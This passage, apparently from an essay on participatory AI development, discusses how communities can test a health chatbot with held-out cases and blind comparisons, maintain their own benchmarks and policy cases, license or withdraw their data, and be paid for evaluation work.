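Participants can check the whole process at once by judging what the trained model does. They need held-out cases, which are cases that were not used to write the rules or train the model. A chatbot trained on the carer's morphine question may answer that question well because it has learned the example, but still give an evasive answer to a woman who asks on a Sunday whether her husband can take two of his tablets together. Drafters can also fit a rule too closely to its examples.

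The simplest method is for the group to collect cases before translation starts, give half to the developer and keep the rest private to test the model. The private cases should include some where a referral is right, such as a man on blood thinners who has just hit his head, because otherwise a model that never referred anyone would pass. If the developer uses the failures to improve the model, those cases are no longer held out, and the next test needs new ones.

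Participants can also write the test questions themselves during testing. In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations of Disability, Health, and Accessibility* (2025), researchers asked 21 people with disabilities, health conditions or access needs to test image generators with prompts they wrote themselves, on subjects they chose. This can reveal problems that neither the developer nor the earlier workshop thought of. Some judges should be people who supplied none of the training material. The Community Scorers have not yet been checked in this way.

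In a fair test, participants compare answers from the new model and from an otherwise identical one trained without their input, in random order and without labels. Small tests are imprecise. If people prefer the new model in 30 of 50 comparisons, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 74 per cent, so there may be no real improvement. If they prefer it in 120 of 200, the interval narrows to about 53 to 67 per cent. Rare failures are even harder to detect. If the chatbot fails to put emergency advice first in one case in 20, a test with ten such cases will miss the fault about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰).

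A bad answer could mean that the drafter misread the remark, the judge misapplied the rule, or training was too weak to change the model. The record and the comparison of versions can help narrow down the cause.

### Keeping control after release

Developers update models and add features, so a test soon goes out of date. Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024) built *Wikibench*, which lets a community maintain its own test data. They worked with Wikipedia's volunteers, who rely on AI to find damaging edits among roughly 290,000 a day. Under the older labelling system, each edit received a label from only one volunteer. With Wikibench, volunteers choose which edits to include, label them individually, discuss them and settle on a shared "primary" label. The individual labels stay visible, so an evaluator can count mistakes on edits that all the volunteers consider damaging as more serious than mistakes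 on edits they disagree about.

In a field study, Wikipedia volunteers also refined the label definitions, decided which edits belonged in the dataset and wrote statements describing it. These volunteers had long-established habits of settling disputes together, which the users of a health chatbot would have to develop.

*PolicyCraft* (2024) describes a similar tool for rules. Members discuss and vote on whether particular cases should be allowed, regardless of the current policy, and use those cases to criticise, revise or propose policies. A community could keep the decided cases and run them again whenever the developer updated its model. PolicyCraft is designed for rules about what is allowed, so it would help less with choosing between two acceptable answers. More recently, Thieme and colleagues worked with the three disability organisations to develop the Community Library Creator,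 a tool for image datasets.

These tools give a community good evidence that a model has failed, but they don't oblige its owner to do anything about it.

### Refusing and withdrawing

A community has more power if the developer needs its permission. Under the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and have the right to control it. The principles are not law, so communities need contracts or licences to put them into effect.

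Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster behind the New Zealand recordings, wrote such a licence. Named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, it treats the broadcaster as the recordings' guardian rather than their owner. Anyone who wants access has to respect Māori values and pass benefits back to Māori people. The licence works best for refusing requests before anything leaves the broadcaster's servers, because it would be much harder to recover a dataset that people had already downloaded.

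Withdrawing data after training could mean several things:

- The developer stops using the material in future models but keeps the current one.
- It deletes its copies of the material, which leaves the trained model unchanged.
- It retrains the model without the material, the surest way to remove its influence.
- It tries to "unlearn" the material by adjusting the trained model, which is cheaper but hard to verify. Researchers have often recovered supposedly unlearned facts with a little further training.
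- It withdraws the model altogether. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models that it had developed with its users' photographs.

Retraining is quick for a small model such as a Community Scorer, so an organisation could reasonably insist on it. For a large chatbot, a developer would probably promise only to leave the material out of the next version. A community should find out which promise it is getting before it contributes.

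The developer also has to be able to find everything that came from the contribution. Deleting the answers people wrote in the IBM workshops would leave in place the thousands of machine-written examples based on them. In constitutional AI, a developer that deleted the carer's rule from the document could not find the labels produced using that rule unless it had logged which principle the judge received each time.

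### Who does the checking, and who pays?

Each of these checks takes participants' time. The six workshops on erasure used 46 hours of it, and the sessions in Vietnam used a little over 100. Two hundred comparisons at two minutes each would take almost seven hours, and the group would have to repeat them after every major update. The work can also be unpleasant. *Provocation* (2024) points out that many participatory projects expose people to demeaning or psychologically harmful AI output, and participants who look for failures have to seek it out.

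Communities can therefore end up doing a company's quality control without pay, which is close to what Sloane and colleagues feared when they wrote about participation and unpaid work. Paying people is affordable at this scale. Nguyen and colleagues paid their 23 participants $1,725 in total, less than many companies would spend on a few days of an engineer's time. Simson and colleagues offered a game about spotting AI-generated music instead of payment. That may be fair when people answer a few optional questions about an imaginary system, but not when bereaved carers are asked to read bad answers about dying.

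A check is worthwhile only if someone can act on the result, even when participants are paid. Birt and colleagues advise researchers to decide beforehand whether they have the resources and willingness to redo their analysis if participants disagree, or they risk wasting participants' time. A developer could set aside money for a second round of drafting and training before it sends out the first draft, and tell participants the last date it can change the model.
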